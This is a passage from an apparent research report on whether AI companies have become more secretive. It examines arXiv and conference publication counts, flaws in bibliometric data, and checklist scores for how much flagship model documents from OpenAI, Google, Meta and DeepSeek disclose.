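The evidence is weaker still for Chinese companies. Cottier and colleagues give a long-run ranking, but Strauss and colleagues include no Chinese companies. National totals are easier to find, but they mix companies with universities. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), organisations in China contributed to 459,932 AI articles between 2019 and 2024, with annual output growing by 119% over the period. The United States had 261,681 articles and growth of 35%. Universities may account for most of the growth. The 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which ranked companies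 and universities together, found that Chinese academic institutions had produced the most AI papers of the previous decade.

Papers may also be a poor guide to what Chinese companies disclose. Cottier and colleagues point out that Tencent has received more patents since 2010 than either Microsoft or Google. A patent publicly describes an invention in exchange for exclusive rights, so a paper count would make a company that moved from papers to patents look more secretive than it was.

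### Company papers on arXiv

Maganur and Kejriwal collected papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category and used a language model to label each one as academic, industrial or mixed, based on its authors' affiliations. They took the affiliations from OpenAlex, or from arXiv's web versions of the papers when OpenAlex had none. If the affiliations were unclear, the model also used the authors' email addresses. In a check of 100 papers, 93% of its labels were correct.

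| Year | Academic only | Company only | Both | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 | 12,520 |
| 2022 | 6,358 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 | 14,805 |
| 2023 | 9,784 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 | 21,847 |
| 2024 | 15,027 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 | 33,061 |
| 2025 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 | 44,832 |

(The four categories for 2021 and 2022 add up to one paper fewer than the published totals.)

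Papers written entirely within companies rose from 729 to 2,594, a factor of about 3.5, and academic papers grew at almost the same rate. Joint company-academic papers grew more slowly, so the share of papers with any company author fell from 38% to 35% among those with known affiliations. This decline is small, and including the papers with unknown affiliations could change it.

Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 unknown papers from each year by hand, then distributed the remaining unknown papers in the same proportions. With this adjustment, papers with a company author made up about 36% of the total in both 2021 and 2025, so the decline in share disappears.

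However, samples of 50 are too small to support conclusions about single years. In the adjusted figures, company-only papers grew by 105% between 2023 and 2024, compared with 56% in the raw data. The adjusted growth rates imply that three of the 50 papers in the 2023 sample came from companies alone, against seven in 2024. Those four extra papers, extrapolated to thousands of unknown papers, account for the whole difference between the adjusted and raw growth.

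The larger problem is that these figures combine every company in the world. To take invented counts for the five labs at the centre of the debate, suppose they wrote 400 of the 1,219 company-only papers in 2023 and 200 of the 1,902 in 2024. Their output would have halved while the company total rose by more than half. The arXiv figures rule out a general decline in industry publishing, but a decline at a few leading labs would be easy to miss.

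### The fall between 2023 and 2024

Strauss and colleagues charted each institution's generative AI papers from 2020 to 2024 and found some evidence of a broad decline between 2023 and 2024. Excluding Meta, Google DeepMind had the largest fall, both in number of papers and as a proportion of its earlier output. Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also had notable falls. Each institution's chart has its own vertical scale, so lines that look equally steep may represent very different numbers of papers.

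The researchers offer two explanations for the decline at DeepMind. It may have held research back for competitive reasons, as the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, and it had also changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, Google's main AI product. Either could reduce the number of papers, but neither explains the declines at the universities.

The falls in the universities' counts also don't fit what happened in the rest of the field. Academic papers in Maganur and Kejriwal's arXiv data rose by 54% between 2023 and 2024, and language-model papers at the conferences studied by Xia and colleagues nearly doubled. The University of Washington moved up Xia and colleagues' ranking between 2019 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues' word filter should also have raised the counts, because its terms became more common. It would be strange if three leading American AI universities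 had all cut back on generative AI research in 2024.

Missing records are a more likely explanation. Strauss and colleagues collected their data in early 2025, when OpenAlex may not yet have had complete entries for many 2024 papers. A paper listed without its authors' affiliations would not appear in a search for Carnegie Mellon or Google. Xia and colleagues were less exposed to this problem. When OpenAlex lacked an affiliation, they had a language model read it from the paper's first page and looked it up by hand if that failed.

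Removing duplicates probably didn't cause the fall. Keeping a paper's peer-reviewed version over its preprint moved some 2023 papers into 2024, while many 2024 preprints had no peer-reviewed version yet and stayed in 2024. This tended to raise the 2024 count.

OpenAlex may also have missed some DeepMind papers because the lab changed its name. An author who wrote "Google Research, Brain Team" in 2022 might have written "Google DeepMind" in 2024, and the matching software would have needed to recognise the new name. Combining Google and DeepMind for the whole period prevents the merger itself from creating a fall, but cannot recover papers that OpenAlex failed to link to either. Searching the affiliation text for "DeepMind" in both years would show how many papers were missed this way.

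But missing records may not explain the whole decline. Strauss and colleagues do not list Stanford, MIT or New York University among the institutions with notable declines. If OpenAlex had been slow to add 2024 papers from everywhere, those three should have fallen too. DeepMind's count also fell more steeply than any university's, so its drop may well reflect both missing records and a real reduction in publishing.

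### Comparing a lab with universities

A comparison group can help to separate the two. If OpenAlex loses papers from labs and universities alike, the universities' fall gives an estimate of the loss, and any further fall at the lab needs another explanation. The calculation uses natural logarithms (ln), which turn proportional changes into numbers that can be subtracted:

*relative change = ln(lab's later papers ÷ earlier papers) − ln(universities' later papers ÷ earlier papers)*

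In an invented example, a lab's count falls from 200 papers to 120 while the count for a group of universities falls from 500 to 400. The lab's change is ln(0.6) = −0.51 and the universities' change is ln(0.8) = −0.22. The difference is −0.29, and raising *e* to that power gives 0.75. The lab's raw count fell by 40%, but its output relative to the universities fell by 25%.

The same answer follows without logarithms. If the catalogue missed 20% of everybody's later papers, the lab published 120 ÷ 0.8 = 150, which is 25% fewer than 200. Logarithms are useful for averaging changes across several labs or following them over several years, because doubling and halving then have the same size with opposite signs.

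The method assumes that OpenAlex misses the same proportion of company and university papers. It has generally been worse at recognising companies, but this doesn't distort the comparison if it is equally bad in both years. If it missed 20% of the universities' later papers and 35% of the lab's, however, the lab would have published about 185 papers, a fall of 8%, while the comparison would show a fall of 25%.

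The choice of universities also matters. Suppose three of the universities in the invented group had large falls and three had small ones, roughly the pattern Strauss and colleagues describe.

| Invented comparison group | Earlier papers | Later papers | Change | Lab's fall relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six universities | 500 | 400 | −20% | 25% |
| The three with large falls | 300 | 210 | −30% | 14% |
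| The other three | 200 | 190 | −5% | 37% |

With the same lab and the same catalogue, the estimate ranges from 14% to 37% depending on which universities are used. A researcher who saw the results before choosing the universities could pick ones that gave a high or low estimate. Using all six is the safest option because Strauss and colleagues chose them for their research contributions, not for what happened to their counts in 2024.

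The number of papers universities actually publish can also change when labs hire their professors. If a lab hires twenty professors who then stop publishing, the universities lose those papers too, and the comparison will make the lab look more open than it is. If the professors keep publishing under the lab's name, the comparison will exaggerate the lab's growth. These effects should be small over one year but could be large over a decade in which companies hired heavily from universities.

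Strauss and colleagues present their yearly counts as charts, so the calculation for DeepMind needs the underlying data. Maganur and Kejriwal give the numbers needed to do it for companies as a group. Between 2023 and 2024, company-only papers rose from 1,219 to 1,902, a log change of 0.445, and academic papers rose from 9,784 to 15,027, a log change of 0.429. The difference is 0.016, so the ratio of company-only to academic papers rose by less than 2%.

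Including joint papers changes the result slightly. Papers with at least one company author rose from 5,842 to 8,314, a log change of 0.353. This is 0.076 lower than the log change for academic papers, a relative fall of about 7%. The papers that companies and universities wrote separately grew at about the same rate, while their joint papers grew more slowly. Joint papers depend on both sides, so their slower growth is weak evidence that companies became more reluctant to publish.

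The affiliations COMET has extracted from arXiv papers up to December 2025 would allow a better test of whether DeepMind published less. Researchers could count the papers naming DeepMind, Google Brain or Google Research in 2023 and 2024, and those naming each of the six universities, without relying on OpenAlex's matching. If DeepMind's count still fell relative to all six, the case for a real reduction would be much stronger. If the universities' declines disappeared, along with most of DeepMind's, OpenAlex would be the likely cause.

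### The companies with almost no papers

Many AI companies have never published much. In a preprint from July 2026, Ioannidis and colleagues examined 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion and found 2,077 papers between them. More than half had published none. OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of the citations, although only eight of its staff had five or more qualifying papers.

The average of 6.6 papers per company is misleading because the typical company published none, and those that did publish averaged at least 13. Some of the companies without papers may do little original research, since a company can reach a billion-dollar valuation by selling a product built on somebody else's model. An absence of papers is stronger evidence of withheld research at a company that trains its own models than at one that uses AI to process invoices.

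The figure of eight for OpenAI depends on which papers count, and press accounts of the study disagree about its authorship rule. The rule could make a large difference. A researcher with ten papers, three of them as first or last author, would meet the threshold of five only if all authorship positions counted. Large technical reports widen the gap, because they can have hundreds of authors but only two can be first or last. The figure should not be read as a count of OpenAI's active researchers.

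The study leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have been among the largest industrial publishers. It also doesn't count blog posts or released models, so a company could score zero even if it explained its work in detail on its own website or let anyone download its models. Leaving out blog posts is a serious omission for OpenAI and Anthropic, which put much of their research on their websites.

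Even a complete count of this kind would not show that companies had become more secretive. A company with two papers might have published twenty a few years earlier, or might have just published its first two. To find a decline, researchers would need to count the same companies' papers in several different years, using the same authorship rule, and allow for the many companies that did not exist in 2015. The study is better evidence that a few companies write most of the papers, and that an investor or regulator could learn little about most of the others from the scientific literature.

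### Papers per researcher

A company that grows quickly will probably publish more papers even if it becomes more secretive. For example, if a lab grows from 100 researchers to 800 and its output doubles from 80 papers to 160, its papers per researcher fall from 0.8 to 0.2.

For companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which began small and grew fast, papers per researcher is usually a better measure than total papers. Papers should be counted fractionally, so that a lab does not get credit for the work of its university partners. The number of researchers should include those who published nothing, because a measure of secrecy must include people whom the company does not allow to publish.

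Cottier and colleagues counted only people who published when they calculated citations per author, which averaged 47 a year at DeepMind, 37 at SenseTime and 26 at Microsoft. Dividing papers by the number of people who published would hide the change in the example above if, say, 80 of the lab's researchers published in the first year and 160 in the second.

| Invented lab | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
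| Researchers employed | 100 | 800 |
| Researchers who published | 80 | 160 |
| Papers, fractionally counted | 80 | 160 |
| Papers per publishing researcher | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of researchers who published | 80% | 20% |
| Papers per employed researcher | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Comparing all three helps distinguish secrecy from a change in how people work. If a lab stops most of its staff from publishing, the share who publish falls. Moving staff from teams of five to teams of fifty instead lowers the number of papers per publishing researcher, because each paper takes more people, though everyone may still appear on one.

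Teams on the main models probably got bigger. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the computing power used for Google's largest publicly announced training run grew about 10 million-fold in 11 years, and that OpenAI's and Meta's grew about a million-fold in six. A lab that once had forty small groups each training its own model might now assign all of them to a single system and publish one technical report. Papers per researcher would then fall sharply even if the report described everything, though such reports often leave out a great deal.

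Headcounts are also hard to compare because companies define "researcher" differently. One may include an engineer who maintains its computing systems, while another includes only people with their own research projects. Reorganisations can also change the ratio of papers to researchers. If Google moves 200 people from open-ended research to improving Gemini and still calls them researchers, its papers per researcher will fall even without a new rule against publishing. Job titles alone will not resolve these problems, but applying the same definition to one lab over several years should at least show the direction of change.

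New staff also need time to produce papers, so the number of papers per current researcher falls when hiring speeds up, even if the lab's publication policy has not changed. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers one year and 200 the next, and each writes half a paper a year, starting the year after joining. In the second year, the lab publishes 50 papers, or 0.25 per current researcher. Dividing by the previous year's headcount gives the true rate of 0.5. This correction is crude, but it avoids mistaking faster hiring for greater secrecy.

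## Did company researchers leave the conferences?

Companies' share of papers at the leading AI conferences was still rising in 2020. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that 22% of papers presented in 2000 had at least one industry co-author, compared with 38% in 2020, and other definitions of an industry paper gave much the same result. Since about 2020, the share has fallen at five of the main conferences. But the conferences have grown so quickly that companies as a group probably present more papers now than they did when their share peaked.

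### The rise to about 2020

Färber and Tampakis point out that companies were publishing more in AI while they seemed to be publishing less in other disciplines. Part of the growth in AI papers came from hiring academics. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that the number of AI professors leaving universities for industry has risen eightfold since 2006.

Companies also mattered more to the field than a 38% share of papers suggests. On 20 standard benchmarks (shared tests for comparing AI systems), companies, alone or with universities, held the best result 91% of the time from 2020 onwards, up from 62% before 2017. If companies stopped presenting even a few of their best papers, the conferences could lose much of the leading work.

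In natural language processing (NLP), the rise came later and was steeper. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) examined 78,187 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and searched the author affiliations for the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list. The share of papers naming at least one of these companies rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. At EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, it rose from 3% to about 25% within a decade.

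The list of companies left out those without publicly traded shares, including OpenAI. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) used a broader definition and found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers had an author from industry. That 25-year average is about twice the highest annual figure that Abdalla and colleagues found. Both studies found growth in industry authorship, and it was especially strong at EMNLP.

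Joint work between companies and universities followed a similar course at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences. Yamauchi and Katsurai, who took affiliations from the papers' PDFs, found that the share of joint papers stayed flat from 2010 to 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and then fell until 2023, when their data end.

Their ranking of companies credits Google with only 57 papers in 14 years, but it counts only papers that companies wrote with academics and presented at AAAI or IJCAI. It excludes papers by Google employees alone and everything Google presented at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. IntuitionLabs' *NeurIPS 2025 a guide to key papers trends stats* puts Google's own count of its accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025 at 175, about three times the ranking's 14-year total.

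### A smaller share of much larger conferences

Coakley and colleagues, whose data show the share falling after its peak between 2018 and 2021, covered AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS. The language model they used to read affiliations did this part of its job well, agreeing with human readers on about 96% of 160 randomly chosen papers. They also counted the papers at each conference:

| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR | All five conferences |
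|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 403 | 270 | 31 | 1,924 |
| 2018 | 1,009 | 621 | 337 | 3,620 |
| 2021 | 2,334 | 1,183 | 859 | 6,616 |
| 2024 | 4,035 | 2,610 | 2,260 | 12,026 |

When a conference grows this fast, a lab can present far more papers and still lose share. Suppose a lab had 60 papers at NeurIPS in 2018 and 160 in 2024. Its output grew 2.7-fold, but the conference grew fourfold, so the lab's share fell from 5.9% to 4.0%. It would have needed 240 papers to keep its share. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that the lab was withdrawing, even though it had 100 more papers than before.

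By the same arithmetic, one of Coakley and colleagues' own conclusions is doubtful. They write that the number of industry papers has declined since the peak, but the chart they cite shows percentages. If the peak came in 2021, the total number of papers grew by 82% by 2024, so the companies' share would have had to drop by 45%, for example from 38% to 21%, before the number of company papers fell at all. If the peak came in 2018, the share would have had to drop by 70%. They call the decline "notable" but don't give yearly percentages in the text. Unless the decline was that large, companies had more papers at these conferences in 2024 than at the peak.

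*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of the industry share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 11.43% for 2020 to 2024. There are good reasons to distrust this figure, which would imply that company researchers had withdrawn from the conferences.

First, the dataset is missing many papers. The researchers identified papers by their DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles, so they missed any paper without one. They found 23,135 papers from the three conferences between 2000 and mid-2024, whereas Coakley and colleagues found 28,124 for 2014 to 2023 alone.

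Many affiliations are probably missing too. Li and colleagues searched OpenAlex's affiliation text for 171 keywords, including company names, so a paper with a blank affiliation would count as academic. In their list of highly cited papers, the first author's institution is blank for the papers on BERT, a language model from Google, and PyTorch, a software library from Meta. The study credits Google with 348 papers at the three conferences in about 25 years, only twice the number Google reported for NeurIPS in 2025. The keyword "tech" could also match Georgia Tech and count academic papers as company papers, but Google's low total suggests that missing affiliations had a larger effect.

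In the same data, industry's share rose quickly at the computer vision conferences after 2020 and slightly at the language conferences. These figures have the same faults, so they are weak evidence that companies moved from one set of conferences to another. Still, the possibility affects how to interpret Coakley and colleagues' results, because none of the five conferences they studied specialises in vision or language. They also left out workshops and the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. In their results, a company that sent fewer papers to the main track at NeurIPS and more to CVPR, the largest vision conference, would appear to be leaving the conferences.

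### Google at NeurIPS in 2025

A better test would count each company's papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for every year from 2021 to 2025, but none of these studies provides those counts. Google counted 175 of its own papers at NeurIPS 2025, which is 3.3% of the 5,290 accepted (NeurIPS, 2025). This mainly indicates the scale of Google's presence. Determining whether that presence has grown or shrunk since 2021 would require a 2021 figure that Google compiled in the same way.

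Other published figures are easy to confuse with paper counts. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists Google 550 times, behind Tsinghua University at 859 and Peking University at 607. These are almost certainly counts of authors' affiliations, so a paper with four Google authors adds four to Google's total. The same page attributes 12,046 entries to China, more than twice the number of papers at the conference. Comparing Google's 550 for 2025 with a true paper count from an earlier year would wrongly suggest rapid growth.

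Google is nevertheless the only company among that list's top eight affiliations. The other seven are universities and research institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong. This kind of count ranks large teams higher, so the list doesn't show who had the most papers, but it suggests that many Google researchers still attend.

### Who writes the company papers

Papers written entirely inside companies are rare at conferences. Of 20,549 papers at AAAI and IJCAI, Yamauchi and Katsurai found 1,919 written jointly by company and academic authors and 18,353 with no company involvement, which leaves at most 277 from companies alone. About 87% of the papers with a company author therefore also had an academic one. The proportion was higher in language research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* reports that 1,574 of 16,226 industry papers came from companies alone, so 90%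 were joint.

Academics also seem to do much of the writing. In AI, the first author usually has the main responsibility for a paper. In 2010, half the joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI had a first author from a company and half had one from a university, but the university share soon rose to about 80% and stayed there. Professors may lead most of these projects, or students may carry them out while working at a company.

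Internships make it hard to tell company-led papers from university-led ones. A doctoral student might spend a summer at Microsoft, run experiments on its computers while supervised by its staff, and then finish the paper back at university. If the student lists the university, the paper has an academic first author, although Microsoft may have chosen the topic and paid for the work. Counting affiliations can't distinguish this paper from one for a professor's project that a Microsoft researcher advised on.

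Abdalla and colleagues measured how common such ties are by looking up the CVs of 681 people with papers at the 2022 ACL conference, one chosen at random from each paper. Students made up 37% of them. Among the students with information online, 74% had held a company internship or scholarship, with shares of 81% in the United States, 75% in China and 65% in Europe. Of the faculty, 66% had received company funding, though only 38% had in Europe.

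These figures are approximate. When another researcher rechecked 20 of the authors, the two readings agreed on whether a person had done an internship only 71% of the time. The CVs also don't show whether a particular paper came out of an internship. A student could have interned at Google in 2020 and written an unrelated paper in 2022. But the results show that a company may have contributed a good deal to a paper that lists only university affiliations, so affiliation counts understate the companies' influence.

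Researchers who hold two jobs have the opposite effect. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examined every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found that many leading authors combine an academic post with one at a major AI lab. It describes their number as growing but gives no figure. Under Yamauchi and Katsurai's rule, a paper is a collaboration if it lists at least one company and one academic institution. A paper written alone by a professor with a part-time job at Meta would therefore count as a collaboration between Meta and the university if it listed both employers.

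More double affiliations would raise the number of company papers even if companies did no more research. If double affiliations have become more common, as Praas and colleagues believe, the share of papers by full-time company staff may have fallen further since 2021 than the overall industry share.

### Joint papers and private work

A company can keep up its presence at conferences through joint papers while withholding the research behind its main products. For example, a lab might present 120 papers in one year. Sixty are by its own staff and describe its main models, and 60 are joint papers on which a quarter of the authors work for the lab. Five years later it might again present 120 papers, but only five are its own and 115 are joint.

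Giving the lab full credit for every paper would show no change. Dividing the credit among authors would show a fall of more than half, from 60 + 15 = 75 papers in the first year to 5 + 29 = 34 in the second. The number of papers written entirely by the lab's staff would have fallen by 92%, from 60 to 5. Researchers who want to detect this kind of retreat should therefore report company-only papers separately, or at least divide the credit for joint ones.

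Companies have practical reasons to keep their confidential work out of joint projects. Students need publications to graduate and find jobs, so a company will tend to give interns projects whose results it is willing to publish. People at partner universities may also later join a competitor. A lab could work with a university on a public benchmark without ever discussing how it trains its next model.

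Yamauchi and Katsurai's comparison of abstracts fits this account but doesn't prove it. They trained a language model to tell joint papers from papers without company involvement. On an equal mix of the two, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing, so most joint papers read much like ordinary academic research. But the test covered only abstracts from AAAI and IJCAI, and companies may be interested in the same questions as universities. An abstract can also describe a subject in general terms without revealing whether the work matters to a product.

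On arXiv, there is no sign that companies as a group have shifted toward joint papers. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data, 78% of AI papers with a known company author were joint in 2021 and 74% in 2025. After correcting for papers with unknown affiliations, the share is about three quarters in both years. However, a change at a single lab would hardly affect these figures.

Company-only papers make up about a quarter of arXiv papers with a company author, roughly twice the share at AAAI and IJCAI. The comparison is loose because the periods and subjects differ. One possible reason for the gap is that a company team can post a paper on arXiv without submitting it to a conference, while a student co-author has strong reasons to insist on submitting it.

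### Which companies still come

Microsoft and Alibaba were the two largest corporate contributors of joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI. Between 2021 and 2023, joint papers from Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in China, rose from 79 to 101, while Alibaba's fell from 137 to 61. The conferences' combined size barely changed, from 2,240 papers in 2021 to 2,217 in 2023 by Coakley and colleagues' count, so growth in the conferences can't explain the difference.

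| Joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia | 34 | 80 | 79 | 101 |
| Alibaba | Outside the top five | 90 | 137 | 61 |

Alibaba's fall of 55% is one of the clearest declines for any single company in the conference data, but it doesn't establish that Alibaba became more secretive. The company may have written more papers without academic partners or sent its work to other conferences. It has also released the weights of many of its Qwen language models, which a count of papers doesn't include. Praas and colleagues report that one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025 came from a team led by Qwen researchers, so the company had not abandoned conferences.

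Chinese companies have been more prominent at some conferences than at others. In Li and colleagues' data for 2000 to 2024, Alibaba had the most papers of any company at AAAI and IJCAI (474) and at the conferences on the web and information retrieval (437). SenseTime was among the top five companies at the vision conferences with 371 papers, compared with Google Research's 950. At the language conferences, Google Research had 808 papers and Alibaba had 391, with another 249 under DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research institute.

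No Chinese company made the top 15 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The data for those conferences lacked many papers and affiliations, so the ranking probably exaggerates the companies' absence. Judging Chinese companies by NeurIPS alone, or American ones by AAAI and IJCAI, would be misleading. Google looks minor in Yamauchi and Katsurai's table but dominant at the vision conferences, while Alibaba looks more prominent in the table than at the vision conferences.

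OpenAI and Anthropic have never had a large presence at the conferences. Each publishes about a dozen papers a year, and even if it had sent all of them to NeurIPS in 2024, they would have made up well under 1% of the programme. The industry share at the conferences therefore depends almost entirely on larger publishers such as Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, and would not visibly change if OpenAI stopped submitting papers.

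Companies can also take part in a conference without presenting research papers. The Expo at NeurIPS 2025, a part of the programme for industry, had 20 demonstrations, 19 talks and panels, and 11 workshops. A lab that came only to show its products and recruit students would not appear in counts of authors' affiliations.

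## Do the papers still say how the systems were built?

Until 2022, OpenAI and Google usually published the size, design and training details of their largest language models. Since 2023 they have withheld nearly all of this, while Meta and DeepSeek were still publishing most of it at the end of 2024. Counting papers can't show this change, so researchers have to read the documents and score how much they disclose.

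### How to score a document

Researchers usually score methods specification with a checklist. For a language model, six items cover most of what another team would want to know:

| Item | Stated | Partly stated |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Type of network, number of layers and their width | Type of network only |
| Parameter count | A number | A range |
| Training data | Sources and amounts | Some sources, or amounts alone |
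| Compute | Total calculations, or enough about hardware and time to work them out | Amount of hardware or training time alone |
| Hyperparameters | The main settings | Some of them |
| Evaluation procedure | Tests, prompts and scoring rules | Tests and results, with gaps in the method |

Parameters are the model's weights, and compute is the amount of calculation used in training. Hyperparameters are settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. A document earns one point for an item it covers fully, half a point for partial coverage and nothing if the item is absent, so the highest score is six.

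At least two people should mark each document separately, because many cases are arguable. For example, Meta disclosed that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but not how many chips it used. That is enough information to estimate the total compute, but not to repeat the training run.

The readers then measure how often they agree. In their 2025 index, Wan and colleagues had two people mark 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. The two disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 marks, an agreement rate of 89.4%. Raw agreement can be flattering, though. Two people who each marked 95% of items "absent" at random would agree about 90% of the time. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

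*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

The companies averaged about 31 points out of 100 before they responded to their marks. Two readers who gave out points at random at that rate would agree 0.31² + 0.69² = 57% of the time. Kappa is then (0.894 − 0.57) ÷ 0.43, or about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is a good result for a task that involves so much judgement.

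Two readers can also agree because both missed the same sentence. For six companies, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for the same information as their human team. On average, the agent found more than the team on 13 items per company and less on eight. But on items about data, compute and training methods, it found extra information at most once per company. Companies put those details in a few long documents, which people read carefully, but scatter their policies over many web pages. A mark of "absent" is therefore more reliable for items about how a company built its model than for items about how it polices the model's use.

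Some evidence suggests that documentation of this kind helps other researchers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* reports an attempt to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies. The team dropped eight because it could not get the necessary data or hardware, then reproduced six of the other 22 fully and five partly. It succeeded at least partly with 86% of the papers that shared both code and data, and with 33% of those that shared only data. These percentages are rough, since they seem to represent six of seven papers and five of 15. Studies that described their data better were also more likely to be reproduced. The eight dropped studies show a limit of any checklist, since a university could not repeat a training run that needs thousands of chips even if the paper had a perfect score.

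### Gundersen and Kjensmo's 400 papers

The standard model for this work comes from before the era of large language models. Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, examined 100 papers from each of four conferences: IJCAI in 2013 and 2016, and AAAI in 2014 and 2016. They analysed the 325 that reported experiments, marking each paper true or false on 16 items in three groups:

- Method (five items): whether the authors explicitly stated their problem, objective, research method and research question, and whether they outlined the algorithm in pseudocode.
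- Data (four items): whether they shared the training, validation and test data, and the results.
- Experiment (seven items): whether they stated a hypothesis and a prediction, described the setup, specified the hardware and software, and released the code for the method and for the experiment.

A paper's score is the average of its shares in the three groups. A paper with two of the five method items, one of the four data items and two of the seven experiment items would score (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.29) ÷ 3 = 0.31. The groups have equal weight but different numbers of items, so sharing the test data adds 0.083 to the score, while releasing the code for the method adds only 0.048. This difference may be unintended, but it affects which papers look open.

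The average score was 0.24. No paper had all 16 items or all five in the method group, and 90% had two or fewer of those five. Gundersen and Kjensmo also calculated scores for two less demanding kinds of repetition. A team that writes its own code needs only the method and the data, and a team that also uses its own data needs only the method. The averages for these were only slightly higher, at 0.25 and 0.26. The average full score rose from 0.21 in 2013–14 to 0.27 in 2016, a statistically significant increase.

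These figures make the papers look less informative than they were. For six of the items, Gundersen and Kjensmo accepted only explicit mentions, so a paper that described its problem clearly without calling it a problem could get no credit. Almost no papers explicitly stated a research method or a prediction. By contrast, 69% described the experimental setup, including hyperparameters, though the researchers did not check whether the descriptions were complete. They also do not report having a second person read the papers. The checklist has no items for parameter count or compute, so a modern study would have to add them.

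### Company papers and university papers

*Standing on the Feet of Giants* (Gundersen, 2019) later compared the same 325 papers by affiliation. Universities wrote 268 of them, companies wrote ten, and 47 were collaborations. Ten papers are too few to analyse, so Gundersen combined them with the collaborations. University papers scored higher than this combined group on 15 of the 16 items and tied on the other.

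Only three of the differences were statistically significant. Universities shared training data in 61% of papers, against 40% for the combined group, and specified their hardware in 30%, against 14%. They stated a hypothesis in 6%, while the other group never did. With 16 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance, so three is modest evidence of a real gap. The overall scores, 0.20 for universities and 0.15 for the rest, did not differ significantly. (Gundersen had moved some items between groups, so these scores can't be compared with the earlier 0.24.)

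The combined group is also an imperfect stand-in for the big labs. Eight of its collaborations involved government bodies or private research institutes instead of companies, and Microsoft and IBM accounted for about half of its papers. The groups differed little on experimental setup, the item closest to how the authors built their systems, with 69% for universities and 65% for the others.

Gundersen had expected universities to do better, partly because a company might leave out a few important details to slow its competitors down. If companies did this, they were doing it between 2013 and 2016, when they had a reputation for openness. An earlier study of 402 computing papers, which Gundersen and Kjensmo cite, also found that work with industry authors was harder to repeat. Coakley and colleagues found that the gap at conferences seems to have reversed since 2018. The typical company paper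 has therefore not become less informative relative to university papers, and any large loss of detail must be elsewhere.

### The documents on the main models

The loss of detail is easy to find in the companies' accounts of their flagship models. The table applies the six-item checklist to eight of these documents. The marks for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, largely follow those given by Wan and colleagues.

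| Document | Architecture | Parameters | Training data | Compute | Hyper-parameters | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Partly | Stated | 4.5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-3 (2020) | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated | Stated | 5.5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated | 1.5 |
| OpenAI, o3 (2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | 0.5 |
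| Google, PaLM (2022) | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated | Stated | 5.5 |
| Google, PaLM 2 (2023) | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated | 1.5 |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated | Stated | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek, V3 (2024) | Stated | Stated | Partly | Stated | Stated | Stated | 5.5 |

A second reader might change some of these marks by half a point, especially for evaluation, but the drop from 5.5 to 1.5 is far too large for that to explain.

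OpenAI disclosed more about how it built GPT-3 than it had about GPT-2 a year earlier, so it did not become steadily more secretive. The GPT-2 paper gave the model's size, 1.5 billion parameters, and the source of its training text, about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but omitted the learning rate and the amount of compute. The GPT-3 paper gave both, along with the settings for eight versions of the model, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters. It also listed how much text came from each of five collections, although OpenAI has never properly identified two of them, both collections of books.

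The GPT-4 technical report is about 100 pages long but says little about how OpenAI built the model. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback, and says that it gives no further details of the model's size, hardware, compute, dataset or training method. OpenAI still reported how well the model performed and how it ran the tests, which included a range of academic and professional exams.

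By the time OpenAI released o3, it was also describing its tests in less detail. Wan and colleagues gave it one point out of four for its account of the model's capabilities. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. The GPT-3 paper had a long section on this overlap.

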